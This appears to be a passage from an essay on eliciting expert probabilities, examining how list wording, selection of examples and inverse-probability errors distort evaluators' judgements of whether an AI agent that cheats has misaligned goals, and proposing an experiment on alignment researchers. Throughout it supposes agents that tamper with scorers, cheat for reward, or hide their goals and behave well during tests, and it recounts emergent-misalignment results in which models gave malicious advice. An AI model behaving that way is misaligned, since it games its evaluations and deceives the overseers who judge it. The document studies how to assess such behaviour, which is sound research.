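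Using the same list for both hypotheses doesn't remove the problem if the pull differs between them. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* found that the pull is weaker when people know more about a subject. Evaluators have plenty of experience with agents that make honest mistakes, but probably much less with agents they know to be misaligned. If the pull is 0.1 for aligned goals and 0.5 for misaligned goals, a belief of 20% under both becomes 23% and 35% on the two-option list. The ratio is again 1.5, this time because the evaluator knows less about the misaligned hypothesis.

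### Several kinds of misaligned system

"Misaligned" describes many different systems. One might care only about its score and cheat whenever it can. Another might have goals of its own and cheat when its work conflicts with them. A third might hide its goals and behave well during tests so that people keep trusting it. An evaluator who wants a single likelihood of a behaviour given misaligned goals has to average over these possibilities, weighting each by how common she thinks it is.

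| Kind of misaligned system | Probability of cheating | Share of misaligned systems | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares only about its score | 60% | 10% | 6% |
| Cheats when convenient | 20% | 30% | 6% |
| Hides its goals | 5% | 60% | 3% |
| All misaligned systems | | 100% | 15% |

If the evaluator instead weights the three kinds equally, the average is (60% + 20% + 5%)/3, or about 28%. With a likelihood of 3% under aligned goals, the likelihood ratio rises from 5 to 9.4, and one cheat raises the probability of misaligned goals from 10% to 51% instead of 36%. If she moves only part of the way towards equal weights, with w = 0.3, her estimate is 19% and the ratio is 6.3.

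In this example, equal weights make cheating look more incriminating because they give too much weight to the rare systems that cheat most. They would have the opposite effect if those systems were the most common kind. The equal-weight average also depends on how many kinds are listed. Splitting "hides its goals" into systems that wait for more power and systems that wait for less supervision adds a second 5% entry and lowers the average from 28% to 22.5%.

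Dividing misalignment into several kinds can also change how probable it seems before the agent does anything. Suppose w = 0.3 and an evaluator believes the chance of misalignment is 10%. She would answer 22% if the only options were "aligned" and "misaligned", but her total for misalignment would be 29.5% if the options were "aligned" and each of the three misaligned kinds.

A starting probability that is too high can partly make up for a likelihood ratio that is too low. If the evaluator starts from 22% and uses the ratio of 2.1 from the two-option list, she puts the probability of misaligned goals at 37% after the agent cheats. That is closer to the correct 53% than the 19% she would reach from a starting point of 10%. But the errors don't offset each other when the agent behaves well. Her probability then falls from 22% to 18%, when it should fall from 10% to 7%, so it is still more than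 twice what her own beliefs justify.

### Judging a probability by counting cases

The formula treats the assumption about the agent's goals as a change in the evaluator's beliefs. People may handle such assumptions more crudely, by eliminating the cases they rule out and counting the rest, as Fox and Levav found in *Partition–Edit–Count* (2004).

In one of their problems, a university department plans to interview three candidates, Ames, Boyd and Clark, in an arbitrary order. After two interviews, it judges Ames to be stronger than Clark. It will make Ames an immediate offer if there is at least a 60% chance that Ames is the strongest of the three. Most people cross out Clark, see two candidates left and answer 1/2, so Ames gets no offer. But the three candidates can rank in six equally likely orders, and Ames is ahead of Clark in three of them:

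- Ames, Boyd, Clark
- Ames, Clark, Boyd
- Boyd, Ames, Clark.

Ames comes first in two of the three, so the right answer is 2/3 and the department should make the offer. Beating Clark rules Clark out, but it also makes Ames a stronger candidate relative to Boyd, and simple counting doesn't account for this.

Counting options works even less well for an assumption about an agent's goals, because such an assumption excludes very little. A system with aligned goals can still tamper with a scorer if it misunderstands the task. Suppose an evaluator lists three ways to cheat and three ways to behave well. Assuming aligned goals, she rules out tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary, which leaves one way to cheat among four options, or 25%. Assuming misaligned goals, she rules out nothing and answers 50%. The ratio of 2 between her answers depends entirely on which options she listed and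 which ones she ruled out.

Evaluators who know AI agents well may not judge probabilities by counting cases. Zhao and colleagues (2009) point out that many situations do not suit such numerical strategies. Fox and Levav's first three sets of experiments also mostly concerned cases that people could not tell apart, although their fourth extended the account to cases that people could distinguish.

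### A cheat that someone picked out

Fox and Levav also ran a card game with 104 visitors to a student centre. The experimenter shuffled five cards, one of them an ace, dealt two to the participant and kept three. He looked at his own cards, turned up none, one or two that weren't the ace, and then asked for the probability that he held the ace. The probability is 3/5 in every case. He always has at least two cards that aren't the ace, so turning them up reveals nothing about who has it.

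The participants' median answers were 3/5 when the experimenter turned up no cards, 1/2 when he turned up one, and 1/3 when he turned up two. They had excluded the visible cards and counted the rest. In a follow-up with 126 people, the experimenter either turned up two cards or only pointed to them and said they were not the ace. 8% answered correctly when the cards were turned up and 26% when they stayed face down, presumably because the original five cards were then easier to keep in mind.

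Something similar could happen when an evaluator reads about a cheat that someone else selected. Suppose a researcher runs an agent 1,000 times and looks for a run in which it cheated. An agent that cheats 30% of the time will almost certainly produce one, but so will an agent that cheats 3% of the time. The selected run is therefore almost no evidence about which agent the researcher ran, whereas a cheat in one run chosen at random would favour the first agent by a likelihood ratio of 10. The total number of cheats would be far more informative than the selected run, since the first agent should cheat about 300 times and the second about 30. An evaluator who reads a vivid account of a single cheat and overlooks how the researcher found it would treat it as much stronger evidence than it is.

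### Mistaking one conditional probability for the other

The probability that a misaligned agent cheats is different from the probability that a cheating agent is misaligned. For example, most professional basketball players are tall, but most tall people don't play basketball professionally. Confusing the two probabilities is called the confusion of the inverse.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 agents have misaligned goals and the other 900 have aligned goals. If 30% of the misaligned agents and 3% of the aligned agents cheat, then 30 misaligned agents and 27 aligned agents cheat. The probability that a cheating agent is misaligned is therefore 30 out of 57, or 53%, compared with a 30% probability that a misaligned agent cheats.

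An evaluator could make the mistake in either direction. If she hears that 3% of aligned agents cheat, she may conclude that a cheating agent has only a 3% chance of being aligned. The true figure is 27/57, or 47%.

Or, when asked for the two likelihoods, she may instead give the probability of each kind of goal after a cheat, 53% and 47%. The ratio of her answers is 1.1 instead of 10. An analyst who combines that ratio with the starting probability of 10% gets only 11%, because the calculation counts the low starting probability twice. The mistake doesn't change the ratio when the two hypotheses start out equally likely, because the odds after a cheat then equal the likelihood ratio.

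The title of Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) quotes an inference that may be sound, but a high cheating rate alone can't establish it. The inference also depends on how often a model without the larger problems would cheat on the same tasks.

### How likely within 1,000 runs

The gap between timing formats has a close parallel here, with runs in place of years. An evaluator can ask how likely an agent is to cheat at least once within 1,000 runs, or how many runs it takes for that chance to reach 50%. If the agent cheats with probability r on each run, independently of the others, then

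P(at least one cheat in N runs) = 1 − (1 − r)ᴺ.

The first question can't distinguish likelihoods of 30% and 3% per run, because either makes at least one cheat in 1,000 runs practically certain. It suits rarer cheats, such as one that a misaligned agent attempts once in 1,000 runs and an aligned agent once in 10,000.

| Measure | Misaligned goals | Aligned goals |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of cheating on each run | 0.1% | 0.01% |
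| Probability of at least one cheat within 1,000 runs | 63% | 9.5% |
| Runs until the probability of at least one cheat is 50% | 693 | 6,931 |

In 2023 the fixed-years format doubled the estimated wait for HLMI. Suppose that fixing the number of runs also doubles the implied wait before the AI cheats, under both hypotheses. Evaluators' answers would then imply cheating rates of 0.05% and 0.005% per run instead of 0.1% and 0.01%. The error halves both rates, so their ratio is still 10.

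The shift cancels only if the analyst converts the answers into rates per run. If the analyst instead compares the probabilities of at least one cheat within 1,000 runs, the shift changes their ratio from 6.6 to 8.1 (39% against 4.9%).

The shift may also affect one hypothesis more than the other. If the wait doubles only for misaligned goals, the ratio of the rates falls to 5, and if it doubles only for aligned goals, the ratio rises to 20. A cheat on one randomly chosen run would raise the probability of misaligned goals from 10% to 36% in the first case and to 69% in the second, instead of to 53%.

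The shifts may well be unequal, for two reasons. First, the timing gap varies with the event, since it was large for HLMI but absent at the midpoint for AI systems with subjective experience. Second, an evaluator may be more than 50% sure that an aligned agent would never cheat in this way. She may then settle for a large round number of runs, like a sceptic who has to name a date for HLMI, and this makes the aligned agent look more likely to cheat than she believes it is.

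The formula also fails when one run affects the next. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When agents can see each other's work, a first cheat makes further cheating more likely, so the probability of cheating "within 1,000 runs" no longer corresponds to a single rate per run.

### What the three views predict

The three views of framing effects lead to different expectations about these likelihoods, all of them extrapolations that an experiment could overturn.

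If evaluators have no settled probabilities, the list has no likelihood ratio of 10 to distort, and both answers depend on what comes to mind. Reading about the deleted file might remind evaluators of honest mistakes and raise their answer for aligned goals, while reading about an agent that fooled its scorer might raise their answer for misaligned goals. Small changes in the answer for aligned goals would matter most, because the analyst divides by it. If that answer rises from 1% to 5% while the other stays at 30%, the ratio falls from 30 to 6, and the probability of misaligned goals after a cheat falls from 77% to 40%.

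If evaluators answer different questions, much of the variation should come from what they mean by "cheats" and "misaligned". Someone who counts every broken rule as cheating might answer 30% for a misaligned agent and 3% for an aligned one. Someone who counts only deliberate deception might answer 20% and 0.1%, a ratio of 200 instead of 10, because an agent that means to deceive its users can hardly have aligned goals. The two evaluators could still agree about everything the agent would do. A longer list of options could also narrow what "cheats" covers, for example by including "takes a shortcut and admits it" as a separate option. On this view, the differences should shrink once everyone has the same definition, task and information about what the agent has seen other agents do.

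If evaluators have real beliefs under a consistent bias, an analyst who knows the strength of the pull can reverse the formula:

belief = (answer − w × m/K) / (1 − w).

With w = 0.3, an analyst can convert answers of 36% and 17.1% on the two-option list back to 30% and 3%. But the result is extremely sensitive to the assumed value of w. The table shows the ratio the analyst would recover from these answers for different assumed values of w, when the true value is 0.3.

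| Assumed pull, w | Ratio recovered from the two-option list | Ratio recovered from the six-option list |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5.1 | 7.4 |
| 0.30 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.32 | 18 | 12 |
| 0.34 | 190 | 14 |

On the two-option list, almost all of the 17.1% comes from the list itself, so a small error in estimating the list's pull leaves the analyst dividing by a number close to zero. The same errors do much less harm on the six-option list, where the evaluator's own belief accounts for more of each answer.

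## Ways to ask that would reveal or reduce the distortion

An evaluator who isn't sure how often an agent would cheat can give a probability range instead of a single number. Suppose she says 20% to 50% if the agent has misaligned goals and 2% to 10% if it has aligned goals. The likelihood ratio could then be anywhere from 20/10 = 2 to 50/2 = 25. If she started with a 10% probability of misaligned goals, seeing the agent cheat once would raise it to between 18% and 74%.

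Her real uncertainty about the ratio may be smaller than her two separate ranges suggest. If she is mainly unsure how tempting the shortcut is, the two probabilities will be high or low together, and the ratio will lie between 50/10 = 5 and 20/2 = 10. Separate ranges can't show this, so a questionnaire should also include a question on how many times more likely the cheat is under misaligned goals.

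A range doesn't protect her from the influence of the list either. The table shows what would happen if a pull of w = 0.3 towards equal shares affected both ends of her ranges.

| List | Range if misaligned | Range if aligned | Possible likelihood ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| No influence from the list | 20% to 50% | 2% to 10% | 2 to 25 |
| Two options | 29% to 50% | 16.4% to 22% | 1.3 to 3.0 |
| Six options, one of them cheating | 19% to 40% | 6.4% to 12% | 1.6 to 6.3 |

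Someone who cautiously combined the ranges from both lists would still put the ratio between 1.3 and 6.3, which excludes most of the values she considers possible.

### Ranges for the hottest day

In *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, Smithson and Segale tested whether ranges shift in this way. They reused the question about Sunday being the hottest day of the week, this time for temperatures at Canberra airport, and gave one group the yes-or-no wording and the other the which-day wording. Some participants gave a single probability. Others gave a lower and an upper probability that Sunday would be the hottest day, and another pair that it would not. The participants were psychology students without a strong background in probability, according to *Weather Task with Priming and Precise and Imprecise Probabilities*, the data description in the statistics package betareg.

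Smithson and Blakey (2018), in *New distributions for modeling subjective lower and upper probabilities*, reanalysed the ranges from 171 people. The table gives the share of each group that put the probability of Sunday being the hottest day above 50%. The probabilities in the last two rows are calculated from answers about Sunday not being the hottest day. For example, a lower probability of 40% that it won't be the hottest implies an upper probability of 60% that it will.

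| Probability above 50% | Yes-or-no wording | Which-day wording |
|---|---|---|
| Lower, asked directly | 1% | 0% |
| Upper, asked directly | 30% | 18% |
| Lower, implied by the reverse question | 18% | 12% |
| Upper, implied by the reverse question | 52% | 43% |

The difference between 30% and 18% is less than two standard errors, so it is weak evidence by itself. But Smithson and Blakey also fitted a model to all the answers, and the estimated median was clearly lower with the which-day wording (p < .0001). Letting the wording affect the gap between lower and upper estimates did not significantly improve the model, so the wording seems to have moved the ranges without making them noticeably wider or narrower overall.

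Reversing the question made an even larger difference. The share of people whose upper probability was above 50% rose by 21 points with one wording and 24 points with the other, although the same people answered both questions.

Encouragingly, some participants widened their ranges to cover both partitions when the wording conflicted with the sensible division into seven days. For Sunday, that range would be about 14% to 50%. Smithson and Segale conclude that ranges may be better than single numbers when people have conflicting information about how to divide the possibilities. But people can only widen their ranges this way if they think of the other partition. Otherwise, their ranges cover the doubts they are aware of and leave out the uncertainty that comes from the form of the question.

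### Working back from two lists

If organisers give different lists to two random groups, they can estimate the pull instead of guessing it. Suppose the average answer for an agent with misaligned goals is 36% on the two-option list and 26% on the six-option list, as the formula for partition dependence predicted for a belief of 30%. If the two groups share the same belief and the same pull, the difference comes entirely from the equal shares of 1/2 and 1/6:

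w = (0.36 − 0.26) / (1/2 − 1/6) = 0.10 / (1/3) = 0.3.

Reversing the formula with this w recovers the 30% belief. Doing the same with the answers for aligned goals, 17.1% and 7.1%, recovers 3%, which restores the likelihood ratio of 10.

In *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, Clemen and Ulu report experiments that support the model behind this formula, and preliminary evidence that a simple correction based on the model reduces partition dependence. They studied continuous quantities, such as prices or temperatures, so their work only indirectly supports correcting judgments about an agent's behaviour.

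The model also allows a correction that doesn't require knowing w. Suppose the evaluator believes that an agent would tamper with the scorer 10% of the time if misaligned and 1% of the time if aligned, and that these cases are part of the 30% and 3% for cheating in general. When asked only whether the agent would tamper, she answers 22% and 15.7%. Subtracting these from her two-option answers for cheating cancels the equal shares and leaves 14% and 1.4%. The ratio for all other kinds of cheating is therefore 10, which matches her beliefs. However, this correction depends on tenths of a percentage point. If she rounds her answers to whole numbers, the ratio becomes 14, and if she rounds to the nearest 5%, the second difference is zero and the ratio is undefined.

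### When the groups or the pulls differ

Random assignment makes the beliefs of two groups similar, but not identical. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 20 points and each group has 100 people, the belief recovered for misaligned goals has a standard error of about 2 points, which is tolerable for a belief of 30%. For aligned goals the standard error is about 4 points, more than the 3% the analyst is trying to measure. Reducing that error to half a point would take about 7,000 people in each group.

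Giving everyone both lists would remove much of this noise, but people remember their first answer. If each person's second answer falls halfway between her first answer and the one she would have given afresh, the six-option answers become 31% and 12.1% instead of 26% and 7.1%, and the correction gives a ratio of 3 instead of 10. *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* proposes a statistical model to estimate and correct both this carryover and partition dependence. Researchers can also randomise the order of the lists and analyse the first answers separately.

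The pull may also differ between lists. In the next table, the evaluator's beliefs are still 30% and 3%, but the analyst wrongly assumes that the pull is equally strong in both lists.

| Pull on two options | Pull on six options | Recovered belief if misaligned | Recovered belief if aligned | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 30% | 3% | 10 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 28.9% | 5.3% | 5.5 |
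| 0.3 | 0.2 | 31.1% | 0.08% | about 410 |

There is some evidence that pulls do differ this much. Suleymanov (2025), in *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting*, reanalysed an experiment by Benjamin and colleagues in which 308 Berkeley students judged how many heads would come up in ten tosses of a fair coin. His formula raises each belief to a power, λ, and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%:

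answer for an option = belief^λ / (sum of belief^λ over all the options).

With λ = 1 people report their beliefs accurately, with λ = 0 they give every option an equal share, and with λ above 1 they exaggerate the differences. Taking the true probabilities as the students' beliefs, Suleymanov found these best-fitting values:

| Options | λ |
|---|---|
| Each number of heads from 0 to 10 | 0.82 |
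| 0–3, 4, 5, 6 and 7–10 heads | 2.17 |
| 0–4, 5 and 6–10 heads | 0.05 |
| A yes-or-no question about one number of heads | 0.70 |

On the three-option list, the students gave each option a probability of nearly a third, although the true probability is 25% for exactly five heads and 38% for each of the other two. On the five-option list, they exaggerated the differences between the options. Suleymanov attributes this to people feeling more confident about some divisions than about others.

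His formula would also give a different correction for the evaluator's answers. If she considers the five ways of not cheating equally likely, her answers on the two lists imply beliefs of 31% and 1.6%, a ratio of 19 instead of 10. Both formulas fit each pair of answers exactly, so we can't tell from the answers which correction is right.

Using only one kind of question may be safer. Suleymanov recovered the students' beliefs from the yes-or-no questions alone, by assuming that λ was the same for all of them and that the beliefs added up to 100%. The results were close to the true probabilities, except that the students overestimated the probability of five heads and of the most extreme outcomes, as people had in earlier studies. A correction should preserve mistakes like these, because they are part of what people believe.

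The same approach works with w. Suppose an evaluator answers a separate yes-or-no question about each of the six things an agent might do. Her answers should add up to

(1 − w) × 100% + 6 × w × 50% = 100% + w × 200%.

A total of 160% would therefore indicate a pull of 0.3. Analysts would have to measure the pull in the people whose answers they want to correct. The best-fitting λ was 0.69 for the Berkeley students across all the lists, but 0.23 for 104 customers at a food court in Pittsburgh.

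### Forecasts that assume a result

Experts can also answer questions about hypothetical evidence. In a 2025 pilot, the Forecasting Research Institute and METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters about a threefold acceleration in AI progress. They defined this as a two-year period before 2029 in which effective compute grows as much as it did in the six years from 2018 through 2023. Effective compute combines the computing power used for training with improvements in algorithms.

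The median probability was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. When both groups assumed that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%, respectively. Assuming a better-than-human score on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, made little difference because many participants already expected AI to achieve this by 2027.

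A person's probabilities before and after seeing the evidence imply a likelihood ratio, though they are not themselves likelihoods. Going from 8% to 18% raises the odds from 8/92 to 18/82, a ratio of about 2.5, while going from 20% to 20.5% implies a ratio of 1.03. These figures are rough because the median before and the median after may come from different people. Evaluators could likewise give their probability that an agent has misaligned goals before and after learning that it had cheated.

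The pilot also showed how hard it is to get respondents to assume the same thing. The experts gave each of four extreme events, such as global energy use halving or doubling within a year, a median probability above 18%, while the superforecasters' medians were all below 0.5%. The gap remained when both groups were asked to assume a threefold acceleration. In their written explanations, the experts generally took the acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived, while the superforecasters disagreed about whether it did. The organisers had defined the acceleration carefully and would not have discovered these different readings from the numbers alone. METR treats the results as suggestive only, because the sample was small and some answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

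### Predictions made before a surprising result

In early 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and their colleagues reported that training a model to write insecure code without telling the user could make it misbehave on unrelated subjects, which they called emergent misalignment. Some of the models gave malicious advice or asserted that AI should enslave humans.

Before releasing the emergent misalignment results, Evans and his colleagues mixed them into a long list of plausible outcomes and asked researchers who didn't know the results to rate how surprising each outcome would be. According to Evans's account in *On Emergent Misalignment*, the researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans. Evans told 80,000 Hours that it was a "little survey", so it is weak evidence about the field as a whole. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*,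 a follow-up paper, nevertheless presents the responses as evidence of an alarming gap in researchers' understanding of alignment.

Survey organisers could avoid hindsight bias by asking about a mixed list of behaviours without revealing which one occurred. After the release, some people said the result was obvious, but nobody can tell whether they would have predicted it. An evaluator who knows that an agent cheated may likewise overestimate how likely this was beforehand.

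Ratings of surprise can't replace probabilities, though. Two people might both call a behaviour "very surprising" when one means a probability of 5% and the other 0.1%. If those were their probabilities for the behaviour under aligned goals, and they gave it the same probability under misaligned goals, their likelihood ratios would differ by a factor of 50. The survey also asked what would follow from a known kind of training, which is easier to specify than aligned or misaligned goals.

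### An experiment on alignment researchers

In an experiment combining these ideas, alignment researchers would read about one agent and one task, including how the work is scored and what the agent has seen other agents do. They would then judge the agent's behaviour twice from the same options, once assuming it has aligned goals and once assuming it has misaligned goals.

Before giving any probabilities, respondents would classify short cases. Does an agent cheat if it breaks a rule by accident, or if it takes a shortcut and admits it? Does it have misaligned goals if it wants only a high score? The organisers would then explain the intended definitions and test everyone again, but keep the original classifications for the analysis.

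Each researcher would receive one of three lists at random. The table shows the expected answers for beliefs of 30% and 3%, assuming a pull of 0.3.

| List | If misaligned | If aligned | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats, or does not cheat | 36% | 17.1% | 2.1 |
| Cheats, or one of five ways of not cheating | 26% | 7.1% | 3.7 |
| One of five ways of cheating, or does not cheat | 46% | 27.1% | 1.7 |

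Two lists would be enough to calculate w, but testing the formula requires a third. The list with five ways of cheating provides the test, because the formula predicts its answers from the answers to the other two. About 100 people per list would be enough to detect a ten-point difference between lists, but far too few to correct the answers about aligned goals precisely.

Someone still has to decide which options to list separately. *How many alternatives?* (2009) considers how a rational person's preferences might determine this. An evaluator who would shut down an agent for tampering with its scorer, but only retrain it for exceeding its permissions, has a reason to list the two behaviors separately.

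The researchers would also answer the question in the opposite direction. The organisers would tell them to assume that 100 of 1,000 agents have misaligned goals, and ask for the probability that an agent that cheats is one of them. A researcher who believes that 30% of misaligned agents and 3% of other agents cheat should answer 53%. Moving that answer 30% of the way towards 50% gives 52%, which implies a likelihood ratio of 9.7 instead of the correct 10. But if only 10 of the 1,000 agents were misaligned, the right answer would be 9%, the same pull would raise it to 21%, and the implied ratio would be 27. Asking in this direction can therefore exaggerate the evidence, while asking for the likelihoods understates it. Half of the participants would start with this direction and half with the other.

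The software would then show each person any conflict between her answers. For example, likelihoods of 36% and 17.1% imply a 19% probability that a cheating agent is misaligned, which doesn't fit a direct answer of 52%. She could change any of the numbers, or keep them and explain why. Some weeks later, half of the participants would answer the same list again and the other half a different one.

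Suppose groups that started with different lists still gave different final answers, and people's answers changed almost as much when they saw the same list again weeks later as when they saw a new one. That would favour the view that they have no settled probabilities. Steady answers would not refute that view, because people can construct the same answer twice.

If people are answering different questions, the differences between their answers should be largest among those who classified the cases differently, and small once everyone uses the same definitions. Participants who kept conflicting numbers should also be able to explain how the two questions differ. For example, someone might have counted only deliberate deception as cheating in one of them.

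If people have real beliefs that a correctable bias distorts, one value of w should fit all three lists. After seeing where their answers conflict, the groups should also move towards the same likelihoods, close to those the formula recovered from their first answers. Agreement alone would be less convincing, since the feedback might teach everyone to calculate the same way. The results could also be mixed, with definitions explaining some people's answers and the list explaining others'.

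None of these results would show that the likelihoods are right. If every group ended up at 30% and 3%, researchers would have a consistent opinion about misaligned agents, but it could be as mistaken as the expectations about models trained on insecure code. Those models allow a partial check, because the training is known and anyone can count the responses. Researchers could predict how often a model trained on insecure code, and one trained on secure code, would give a harmful answer to a particular question. The rates are not obvious in advance, since *On Emergent Misalignment* notes that even a question about ruling the world drew misaligned answers only about half the time. But it also describes the models as openly and indiscriminately evil, not strategic, so predicting their behaviour correctly would be little evidence of how well researchers can judge a system that hides its goals.
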